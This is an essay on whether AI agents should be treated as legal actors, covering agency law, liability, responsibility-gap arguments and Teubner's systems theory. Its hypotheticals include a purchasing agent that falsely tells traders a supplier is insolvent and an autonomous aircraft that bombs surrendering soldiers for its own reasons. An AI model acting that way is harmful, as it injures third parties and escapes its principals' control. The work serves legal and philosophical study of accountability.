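# Treating AI Agents as Legal Actors: Systems Theory, Attribution and Accountability

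## Persons, actors and accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking steps without a human approving each one. Companies use such agents to buy goods, answer customers, write software and deal with other companies' agents. When an agent causes harm, a court has to decide whose act it was before it can decide who pays. The obvious candidates are the company that used the agent and the companies that built it. Some legal theorists, most prominently the German jurist Gunther Teubner, would add the agent itself, arguing that the law already treats corporations as actors even though they have no bodies or minds. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether this would make it easier to hold someone accountable or help the people responsible avoid blame.

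They also disagree about how unsettled the law is. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of English lawyers, concluded in July 2026 that existing rules on contracts and carelessness can deal with most harm from AI. People with money at stake sound less sure. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) collect several examples in *Law at the Speed of AI*, though they have a reason to stress the problem because they are promoting their own registration system. Anthropic, which develops AI models, told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that it was unclear when an agent's actions would legally bind the user or the business deploying it. Banks have begun to block outside agents from their customers' accounts because, according to a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, nobody has agreed who is liable when an agent goes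 wrong.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" very broadly. One textbook definition covers anything that receives observations and outputs actions, which would include a thermostat. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses the word more narrowly to mean a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Someone using an image generator decides what to make and when, and the software does that one thing. An agent might instead receive $100,000 and an instruction to turn it into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has set a goal but has not specified which goods to sell, what to tell buyers or whether to hire help.

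In the law of agency, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position. A lawyer who signs a settlement with a client's authority, for example, binds the client. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, the standard summary of the American rules, the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that software gives no such agreement. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) adds that an agent in computer science is an instrument that adds to what a person can do, whereas an agent in law extends the principal's legal personality.

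An AI agent is not, at present, an agent in the law of agency. The 2006 *Restatement* classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kolt observes that its drafters wrote "at present", cited a single article in support and passed over earlier scholarship that favoured the opposite view. Scholars still argue about this classification. The word "principal" is useful for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, whether or not the law recognises it as an agent.

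### Legal persons, legal actors and moral agents

A legal person is an entity that can hold legal rights and duties. The Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes personality in *AI and the Law* as a bundle of abilities to own property, make contracts, owe obligations, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Different persons can have different bundles. A corporation, for example, has fewer rights than a human being. Legal systems have also given legal personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

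A legal actor is an entity whose conduct the law counts as its own acts, whether or not it has rights or property. Most legal persons are also legal actors, but an entity can be one without being the other. The river has rights, but humans perform every act done in its name. Medieval courts held animals criminally responsible, though no animal could own anything or bring a claim. Waltermann (2021) gives this example in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, and also notes that until 1957 a married woman in the Netherlands, though a legal person, could not perform legal acts without her husband's consent. A legal system decides separately what someone can own and what they can do, and legislators can revise either decision.

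A moral agent is an entity that can deserve praise or blame. The standard philosophical view is that moral agency requires rationality, consciousness, and free will or some other kind of autonomy. To deserve blame, someone must have had control over what she was doing and have known, or been in a position to know, what it was. Philosophers dispute whether any AI system could meet these conditions, but much of the writing on legal liability assumes that none does.

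Waltermann rejects the argument that an AI agent cannot be legally responsible because it lacks consciousness or free will. Legislators and judges make legal categories and can apply them to whatever they like, so lacking a moral capacity does not make legal responsibility impossible. They have already applied these categories to corporations, which are not conscious. Defenders of the standard view reply that a corporation consists of human beings and gets its agency from them, while an AI agent working with no human involved has no such source of agency. This reply concerns whether the law should hold AI agents responsible and does not show that it cannot.

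In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to use this idea to avoid liability after its chatbot misled a customer. It argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The Canadian tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and held the airline liable. One reason the Law Commission lists against giving AI systems legal personality is the risk that developers would use them as "liability shields".

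### Four kinds of liability

Under fault liability, people pay damages because they did something wrong, deliberately or carelessly. Accident claims are usually for negligence, which requires the victim to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

Strict liability drops the question of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger pays for what the tiger does, however good the cage.

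Product liability makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products, and the victim must prove the defect but not carelessness. European countries began adopting such rules in the 1980s, partly because the producer was often far removed from the person who was hurt. The European Union's revised directive now also covers software sold on its own, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrongful act, as an employer does for an employee, so it requires a wrongdoer. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce therefore concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in English law, because the system is not a legal person and cannot itself be liable for anything. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI system.

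### Five functions of accountability

Whether a rule improves accountability depends on what one wants accountability to do. Five functions matter when an AI agent causes harm.

- Compensating victims. Someone with money makes good the loss. For this purpose it hardly matters whether the payer did anything wrong, and an insurer will do as well as a culprit.
- Deterring carelessness. The prospect of paying leads people to take precautions. Blycha and colleagues argue that sanctions change human conduct through a person's body, assets and feelings, and that an AI agent has none of these in the ordinary sense. A fine has to reach some human or company that can lose money and can change the agent.
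- Obliging someone to explain. A person or organisation has to give an account of what happened, with consequences for refusing. This gets harder as agents delegate. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task spread across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions, in Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026).
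- Placing blame. Victims often want a finding that somebody did wrong, which is a different thing from a cheque. Here moral agency matters most, and some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being morally responsible.
- Preventing a repeat. Someone corrects the system, changes how people use it or switches it off. In 2024 New York City launched a chatbot that told business owners they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, as Farrar recounts, so blame was awkward to place. It was much less awkward to say who ought to fix the chatbot.

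These functions can conflict. A victims' fund financed by a flat levy on every AI company would compensate people quickly but weaken deterrence, because a careless company would pay no more than a careful one. Dismissing the employee who switched the agent on might satisfy a demand for blame without changing how the agent behaves. A claim that some legal status for AI agents would "close the accountability gap" is therefore hard to assess until its author says which function is failing.

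### The supplier case

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to arrange purchases with other traders. The agent runs on a bought model that one company developed and a software firm adapted for the wholesale trade. The agent falsely tells the other traders that a supplier is insolvent, and the supplier loses €400,000 of orders before it discovers and corrects the error. Every human involved took reasonable care. The developer and the software firm tested their work properly, and the wholesaler supervised the agent as closely as a sensible business would. The supplier has no contract on which it could sue any of the three companies.

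The supplier has lost money, but nobody has been hurt and no property has been damaged. English and German negligence law protects bodies and property much more readily than expected income, and product liability rules are mostly limited to injury and property damage. A claim for physical harm would be easier, but it could still fail. The Law Commission imagines a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. The makers would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because a small risk of a foreseeable kind of harm is enough. They might still escape liability, because if they took every reasonable precaution they breached no duty. The supplier faces the same obstacle, in addition to the limits on recovering financial loss.

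The message raises another problem, because no human decided to send it. Many legal rules about false statements depend on what the speaker knew or ought to have known. The Law Commission gives a similar example, in which a company's AI system learns that false statements persuade investors and sends them out with no employee checking. The relevant criminal offence requires knowledge or recklessness, and the Commission thinks both might be hard to prove. If a human clerk at the wholesaler had announced the insolvency without checking, a court could ask whether the clerk had been careless and, if so, whether the wholesaler was vicariously liable, though the rules on financial loss would still be an obstacle. When an agent sends the message, there is no clerk whose carelessness the court can consider, and the wholesaler can defend itself by showing that it took care.

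Three companies also had a part in what happened, and each can blame the others. In the Law Commission's example of a medical diagnosis system, the hospital can stop using the system at any time but had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the training data has no contact with patients but may have strongly influenced the results. It is unclear which of them owes the patient what. Long supply chains are not new, and in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) the British courts accepted that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a consumer it had never dealt with. But the snail in a bottle of ginger beer in that case suggested that someone at the factory had been careless, whereas all three companies in the supplier case did their jobs.

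Arguably, the supplier should bear its own loss. The Law Commission points out that plenty of harm leaves nobody liable even when only humans are involved. On this view, a liability gap, where the victim of a machine's conduct has no one the law will hold liable for compensation, needs filling only if it defeats the purposes of liability. That seems right but incomplete, and it means that an unpaid loss alone is weak evidence that the gap needs filling. But the supplier can reasonably reply that the wholesaler chose to automate its correspondence and keeps the savings, while the supplier had no say and is €400,000 of orders worse off.

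A legislator or court could answer the question of whose act the message was in four ways:

1. Treat the agent as a tool, so that each company is liable only under the ordinary rules on fault and defective products.
2. Attribute its act to a human principal, so that the message counts as a statement by the people running the wholesaler's business.
3. Give it partial legal capacity, so that the agent counts as an actor for limited purposes and the wholesaler answers for what it does.
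4. Make it a legal person with its own assets, so that the supplier sues the agent and collects whatever those assets will cover.

A judge who treats the agent as a tool looks at how the companies built, tested and supervised it, and the supplier probably loses. If the message instead counts as the wholesaler's own, the judge can start from the fact that it was false.

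## The responsibility gap argument

Some philosophers see a problem in cases like the supplier's that changing the law would not solve. They argue that nobody is morally responsible for some of what a learning machine does, so it would be unjust to make a human suffer for it. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) introduced both the argument and its name.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary objects to show that responsibility depends on control. Someone who burns down his own house with a normal candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer. A user has control when he knows from an operating manual (or, for a candle, from common knowledge) what the thing will do and can decide how to act. Where nobody had enough control, nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a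 sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, people treat the loss as an accident and society bears the cost.

His argument about learning machines has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot predict or control some of what those machines do.
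3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Most of the paper defends the second step. A programmer who writes software line by line can find and correct mistakes by reading the code. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its developer has to infer what it has learned by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, reduces the developer's control further. For example, a lift system that adapts to a week-long conference on the 34th floor has to try things out while people are using it, and some of the trials will fail. A better programmer could not have removed these errors, because the system learns by making them. Software agents also act where their makers cannot see them, and a person cannot effectively supervise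 a machine that is too fast or has better information than they do.

Suppose the lift strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it hits a child while galloping. Matthias doubts that anyone could justly blame the manufacturer or the parents. He thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it has to face the responsibility gap.

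He says much less about the third step. He writes that the erroneous behaviour belongs to the machine and not to its designer or operator, but to say that a machine did something is not yet to blame it. (Matthias later argued for treating some machines as persons.)

One of Matthias's examples fits his argument badly. The programmers of a system for detecting lung cancer made it err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. A healthy patient then receives a frightening diagnosis. Matthias thinks the programmers are not responsible, since they did the best they could and everyone knew the system's limitations. But the programmers foresaw this kind of error. They are excused because the risk was worth taking, and surgeons and bridge builders had that excuse long before machines could learn.

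### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. In its example, an AI-controlled aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system does not malfunction or misunderstand its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI system is in control.

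Putting the programmers on trial would be fair if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the military about the weapon's limitations, and a system that learns and acts autonomously can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the aircraft is a more promising candidate. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, Sparrow accepts that she is responsible, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks holding her responsible stops being fair once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence its actions but don't determine them.

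Sparrow argues that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a machine's wages or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that made people feel they had wronged it if it later proved innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever be able to suffer in this way.

Sparrow goes further than Matthias and concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons at all. He argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each killing, partly because the enemy's lives deserve that much respect and partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He thinks requiring a human to approve each strike would help only for a while, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions. A pilot who relies on an AI system to tell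 friend from foe has already handed over part of the decision.

The argument depends on a strong kind of autonomy that Sparrow does not say any existing weapon has. His best illustration is the child soldier, who makes real choices but is too young to be fully responsible for them. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons may likewise be too independent for their commander to answer for them and not developed enough to answer for themselves. The comparison seems to count against his argument, because most people do blame the adult who armed the child, and blame that adult more because the child was too young to know better.

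### Danaher's retribution gap

Outside war, much of the worry is about money. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher thinks that part is fairly easy to deal with, because legislators can turn to strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund. He is more interested in punishment. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and psychological experiments suggest that they punish according to blameworthiness even when they say they care more about deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. People will then want to punish someone but find nobody who deserves it.

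The makers might still bear some blame, but Danaher argues that it would be too little. When a large team builds a sophisticated robot, no member controls the result, and each member's share of blame falls far short of what a death seems to call for.

He considers borrowing the military doctrine of command responsibility, so that senior managers would answer for their company's robots as officers answer for their troops. Managers who knew the rule in advance would have a reason to be careful, and punishing them would be less unfair. But the doctrine has a troubling history. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

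Danaher also admits that a strict believer in retribution could deny that there is a gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. He replies that the unsatisfied desire for retribution is dangerous in itself. People may turn on a scapegoat or lose respect for the courts. A manufacturer could also exploit the desire by designing a robot to attract blame that the manufacturer deserves. In one experiment that Danaher cites, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous, and in another they blamed robots more when they looked human.

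### Four gaps

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher are mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that gaps can also arise in other forms of responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | A car with an automated driving system has an avoidable crash that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
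| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system led her to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | Private contractors cannot or will not say why their software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits in some American states |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that limiting her product's harm to users is not her job |

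These gaps need different remedies. A perfectly transparent diagnostic system would help a doctor explain her decisions, but it would not help with a manager who thinks harm is someone else's responsibility. Not every gap depends on machine learning. Large bureaucracies have long made decisions for which no single official was to blame, a situation political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes this problem worse by adding more participants and making the system harder to understand.

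In the supplier case, the wholesaler may not be culpable, but it can still owe the supplier an explanation and a promise to change how it uses the agent. Those duties do not depend on anyone having foreseen the particular message.

### Control over deployment

Some critics dispute the premise that humans lack control. An officer who has a real choice about whether to send an autonomous weapon controls whether anyone is exposed to the risk. She does not have to pick the target to have this control, just as a general does not have to aim each soldier's rifle. The wholesaler has similar control over its purchasing agent because it can switch the agent off or stop it from writing to other traders.

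Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, also places responsibility on the humans who decide when and how to use force. Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if using it would have spared civilians. An officer deciding whether to use AI is choosing between risks, which is a normal part of her job.

Sparrow would answer that the officer who deploys an autonomous weapon controls whether it flies but not whom it kills, so it is unfair to blame her entirely for the killings. This is a good reply to the charge that she massacred prisoners, but a poor one to the charge that she sent a badly tested weapon to a place where soldiers might surrender. Her control over deployment therefore supports holding her responsible for running that risk. If the risk was reasonable, she may deserve no blame, and if it was reckless, she may still deserve less than a pilot who bombed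 the prisoners deliberately. The remaining gap is the difference between the blame she deserves and the blame a human would have deserved for the same act.

Someone could also volunteer to fill the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a robot's actions in advance. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about opaque AI systems in healthcare, agree that gaps exist and cause serious moral problems. They propose that those involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. Both proposals work only if somebody volunteers, whereas Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility when its chatbot misled a customer.

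### Known failure rates and language-model agents

Matthias was especially concerned about machines that keep learning after their makers have sold them. Many current AI agents run on a language model whose weights the developer fixes before release. Fixing the weights restores rather little control, because nobody can just read them to find out what the model will do, and an agent's behaviour also depends on what it has stored and encountered since. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses long-running agents that remember past interactions and adapt over time. Two companies could start with the same model and, after some months, have agents that behave quite differently.

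Leibo and colleagues also describe a different obstacle, which is that harm may be practically impossible to trace to any one person or organisation because contributors around the world may have written the code on which an agent runs. In that case the responsible person can't be found, whereas Matthias claimed that no one is responsible. Writers often use one term for both problems. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

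The premise about knowledge has a weakness that matters more for these agents than it did for lifts. A company may be unable to predict an agent's next mistake but still know roughly how often it makes mistakes of that kind. Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends 200,000 messages a year, and testing has shown that one in 100,000 contains a damaging falsehood about another trader. The wholesaler should expect about two such messages a year, so it can hardly claim to be surprised when one harms a trader, even though it could not have predicted which trader that would be.

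Matthias anticipated this point and dismissed it in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he wrote, that is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help decide who is responsible. But responsibility does not require a guarantee. Sparrow holds an officer responsible for ordering an artillery barrage even though she does not know where each shell will land. Liability in negligence also depends partly on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise event.

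A known failure rate makes this kind of harm foreseeable, so the claim that nobody could have known mostly fails. There may still be nobody to blame, but for a reason that has little to do with machine learning. If the wholesaler had compared the agent with human clerks, found that the clerks made more mistakes, and set up a quick way to correct false messages, it might have been right to run the risk. The supplier would then be the victim of a foreseen and justified risk, like the patient with the false cancer diagnosis.

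Failure rates are also less informative when the task is open-ended. Knowing how often an agent misreports insolvencies is little help in predicting what it will do when given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million. Its operator may be able to foresee only that it might harm someone somehow. That is too vague to suggest a particular precaution, but it is a reason to limit the agent's permissions and spending. If the operator knows she cannot list the ways the agent might fail and gives it broad powers anyway, that knowledge is relevant to whether she is to blame.

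### Too many responsible people

Someone may be responsible even if nobody is culpable. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects both the pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI systems, and the optimists, who hope to bridge the gap. Tigard regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can adapt to new technology. After an accident, they can demand an explanation, insist on a repair or stop trusting the operator, even if there is no culprit. This seems right for much of ordinary life. But people can also use flexible practices to hold the wrong person responsible, which is Danaher's worry about scapegoats, and they may not have adapted their practices even if they could.

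Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that there is too much responsibility. He focuses on answerability. A person is answerable when others can properly ask her to account for what she did. In his view a person is answerable for harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she fulfilled the duty perfectly.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive on. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to hear from him what happened, that he had taken care and that he recognises his part in it. To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today still has a reason to do the next best thing,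 such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. In the same way, once the driver has had an accident, his duty to avoid accidents becomes a duty to answer for what happened.

Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users all had some part in how the lorry behaved and some duty to prevent accidents. If each of them satisfies both conditions, the parents have many people to question.

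Kiener acknowledges that answerability is not blameworthiness, so his argument does not narrow the culpability gap. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and deny that the blameless driver is answerable. Kiener's argument also faces a practical difficulty, because he accepts that "I did my best, but I failed" can be a sufficient answer. If twenty people each truthfully said this to the parents of a dead child, the parents might reasonably feel that nobody had answered them. Kiener thinks the real challenge is how to deal with so many responsible people.

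### What is bad about a gap?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, identifies a group of writers who accept that gaps exist but see little reason for concern. They can point out that it is unclear why a gap is bad. If an AI system halves the number of fatal accidents and nobody is to blame for those that remain, it is odd to prefer the old arrangement because more people could be blamed under it.

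Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a careful version of this view by Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though every engineer took reasonable precautions, and people accept this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if it reduces overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they object that lawyers still disagree about what counts as reasonable care in designing and using AI, whereas engineers know what it means for bridges. Saying that a gap is harmless as long as everyone took reasonable care therefore assumes an answer to that question.

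They also describe the harm a gap can cause. People who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. These are good reasons to worry, but they are about incentives and money, which a legislator can partly address without finding someone to blame. Danaher's later *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome.

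### Moral gaps and liability gaps

Matthias wrote that he would usually treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. This makes his conclusion look more alarming than it is, because a gap in moral responsibility can occur without a gap in legal responsibility, and vice versa.

Self-driving cars can create a gap in moral responsibility without creating a gap in legal liability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, companies such as Volvo intend to accept strict liability for accidental harm. If one of their cars injures a pedestrian and no engineer could reasonably have prevented it, the company pays even though nobody deserves blame. This also gives its engineers a reason to make the next car safer.

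War can produce a liability gap even when someone is morally responsible. An officer who knows that an autonomous weapon often mistakes farm vehicles for tanks, but sends it over farmland anyway, is plainly to blame if it kills farmers. But the philosopher Peter Asaro told the Institute that "you don't really have liability in war". The military might sue its supplier over a bad product, but the farmers' families have no comparable claim.

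Sometimes both gaps occur together. Waltermann describes how this can happen under German law when a software agent causes a breach of contract. The agent lacks the legal capacity to act and its operator has violated no obligation, so the other party bears the loss. A legislator could make the operator pay without deciding that the operator had behaved badly.

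## How social systems create actors

In the systems theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), something becomes an actor when people, in communicating with one another, treat certain events as its actions. Philosophers who find a responsibility gap look for someone with the knowledge, control and mental capacities that blame requires, but Luhmann's account of what an actor is relies on none of these. Gunther Teubner has used this theory to argue that some AI agents can be actors and that the law could recognise them.

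### A society made of communications

Luhmann thought of a society as a continuing series of communications, each responding to earlier ones, rather than as a large number of human beings. In his theory, human minds and bodies are indispensable to society but lie outside it, in what he called its environment. For example, nobody can put a thought directly into a conversation. A speaker has to say or write something, and the others respond to her words, whatever she was thinking.

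*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, explains that a communication in Luhmann's theory combines three selections.

Information is what someone communicates, out of everything she could have communicated. Utterance is her choice to communicate it, and to do so in a particular way. Understanding happens when someone else distinguishes the two and responds. If a guest remarks that the room is cold, her host learns both that it is cold and that she chose to mention it, so he may close the window. Even if she only meant to make conversation, the host has understood her in Luhmann's sense, because the exchange can continue from his response.

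Modern societies have several specialised systems of communication, including law, politics, science and the economy, and each operates on its own terms. Judges cite statutes and earlier judgments, and cannot decide a case by citing a share price. Events outside the law can still prompt legal communication, as when investors sue over a fall in the share price. *Between social science and cognitive science* (Langford, 2025) traces this idea of closed but responsive systems to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used the word "autopoiesis" for the way a living thing produces itself.

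### The corporation as a series of messages

Luhmann applied the same thinking to organisations. A collective actor "is not a group of people but a series of messages", as Teubner (2007) puts it in *Rights of Non-humans?*. To be an actor, the series must include messages about itself, which give it a self-description, and people must attribute events to that self-description as its actions.

A wholesaler meets both conditions. Its minutes, accounts and contracts constantly refer to "the company" and set out what it does and who may sign for it. When the purchasing manager signs an order, everyone involved says the company has bought the goods. Even if she resigns the next day and every shareholder sells their shares, the company will still owe the money.

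Many economists reject this picture. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz helped develop the view that a firm is a bundle of contracts between individuals, such as investors, managers and workers. On this view, "the company decided" is shorthand for what some of those individuals did. Teubner replies that companies form strategies and preferences that cannot be reduced to those of their members, managers or owners. For example, a board may adopt a compromise that none of its directors wanted.

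A defender of the contract view can explain the compromise by how each director voted and which voting rules they had agreed to. That may well fully explain what caused the decision, but a trader with an unpaid invoice needs to know whose debt it is, and it is the company's. Luhmann's account is therefore useful to lawyers even if economists are right about what firms are made of.

Teubner's later essay *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital legal subjects?", 2019) extends the comparison to software. He argues that just as a corporation is a chain of messages, a software agent is a flow of information to which people sometimes attribute an identity and a capacity to act. The parallel is looser than he suggests. A company's minutes and contracts are already communications between people, but most of what happens inside an AI agent is computation, which becomes communication only when someone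 responds to the result.

### Why people personify things

In 1522 a church court in Autun, France, tried rats for eating and destroying the barley crop. The court appointed a local jurist, Barthélemy Chassenée, to defend them. He raised so many procedural points that the judges could not decide how much time to give the rats to appear. They adjourned the case indefinitely, and the rats won by default. Teubner opens his lecture with this case, one of more than two hundred well-recorded animal trials in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries.

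Teubner treats these trials as evidence that the range of legal actors changes, though he does not want to bring the trials back. Medieval and Renaissance courts recognized many non-human actors. Scientific thinking then reduced their number until only the individual human seemed a plausible actor, with the corporation tolerated as a fiction. Teubner thinks environmentalists and software developers have since begun to reverse this.

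One reason to personify something that is not human, according to economists, is that dealing with one company is cheaper than dealing with each of its members. Lawyers add that an organisation can outlive its founders. Teubner argues that personification helps people cope with uncertainty. When they cannot work out what causes a thing's behaviour, they can treat it as a partner, doing something, seeing how it reacts and adjusting. They are then uncertain about what to ask or offer next, but they can act on that question.

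Teubner breaks personification down into three presumptions. A trader negotiating with the wholesaler's purchasing agent over a shipment of olive oil treats the agent as a black box. She stops trying to find out how it works and learns from its responses when she changes her price. She also presumes double contingency, meaning that each side could choose differently and that its choice depends on the other's. Her next offer depends on what she expects the agent to accept, and she assumes that its answer will depend on what it expects from her. Usually she presumes addressability as well, and speaks to the agent as she would to a person. People who do this tend to credit the other side with free choice, a point of view and even empathy.

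The philosopher Daniel Dennett's similar idea, the intentional stance, is that people can often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Teubner notes the resemblance but is less interested in prediction. His trader needs a way to decide her own actions, and personifying her partner can give her one even if the partner is not rational.

This is a convincing account of how people negotiate with software, but a less convincing reason for a court to treat the software as an actor. The trader has to choose her next message without knowing what is happening inside the agent. A judge hears the case afterwards, can order the wholesaler to produce its records and can ask an expert what they mean. Even if the expert cannot explain the agent's behaviour, the judge has to decide who should bear a loss, and she can do that without guessing how the agent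 will react.

### Actants and hybrids

Luhmann allowed only humans and social systems, such as companies and states, to be actors. Teubner offers two reasons for this restriction. First, the historical success of collective action made it respectable to personify organisations, but not rats or computers. Second, full personification requires people to have good grounds for supposing that their partner processes meaning and supposes that they do too. Organisations can meet this requirement, but Luhmann thought that artificial intelligence manipulated symbols without forming meaning.

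Teubner avoids this restriction by drawing on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who used "actant" for non-human things that make a difference to what others do. An actant needs no empathy, self-awareness or ability to communicate. It only has to be "recalcitrant", meaning that it resists what scientists currently know and leaves them arguing about how it will behave. Teubner keeps only one of the three presumptions, double contingency. His example is playing chess against IBM's Deep Blue computer. A player has to plan around the computer's possible replies, but can do so without believing that it wants to win.

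Teubner narrows Latour's very broad category. He thinks interaction succeeds only with things that can handle what he calls "proto-meaning", such as adaptable software agents and domesticated animals. He adds that lawyers had already made room for something like an actant when trams got ticket machines. A contract is supposed to require a meeting of minds, but a ticket machine has no mind. Some German jurists proposed that using the tram should be enough to make a contract. The approach that prevailed made the passenger pay for the benefit received, whether or not there was a contract. But this example does not need an actant, because the tram company is the obvious other party and the machine is its way of selling tickets.

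Some situations require abilities that an actant lacks, such as arguing in a political negotiation. For these, Teubner uses Latour's idea of a hybrid, an association of humans and non-humans that combines their abilities. The humans contribute communication skills, and the machine contributes behaviour they could not have predicted. Teubner argues that the humans then act for the hybrid, as managers act for a company.

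Teubner anticipates the objection that the hybrid brings back human actors under another name, since the humans do all the visible acting. He answers that the machine influences them so strongly that the hybrid develops its own preferences and interests. This is plausible for a buyer who has worked with an AI agent for so long that nobody, including her, can say which of them chose a supplier. But he also claims, without offering evidence, that the hybrid perceives itself as a living entity. He illustrates the theory with electronic contracting in which no human takes part, which is an odd example of humans and machines acting jointly.

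### A conversation with a software agent

For Teubner, whether people communicate with a machine or only talk at it depends on information, utterance and understanding. He compares the problem to prayer, where it is much harder to say what would count as a reply from God than to see how a believer addresses him. Even though the machine's ability to communicate is a fiction, its output counts as communication if people can understand it as an utterance containing information and the exchange can continue from there.

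Suppose the trader asks the purchasing agent whether it still wants olive oil from its usual supplier, and the agent says no, because the supplier is insolvent. The answer gives her information about the supplier, but she also notices that the agent has chosen to tell her this, and may wonder whether it is trying to push her towards a different brand. She asks how it knows, and it cites a court notice that turns out to concern another company. Each contribution makes sense as a response to the one before, so the exchange passes Teubner's test. A thermometer would fail because, although it gives information, nobody thinks it chose to report the temperature.

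Teubner's test is easier to pass than it looks. The rats of Autun communicated nothing by eating barley, but the judges summoned them and then debated how to treat their failure to appear, as if the rats were a party that could have come to court. If the observers' interpretation is enough, rats can pass the test in 1522 and fail it today without having changed. Teubner accepts that who counts as an actor varies with history. His test can therefore establish that people are treating an AI agent as a participant, but not that they are wise to do so.

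### Different systems, different actors

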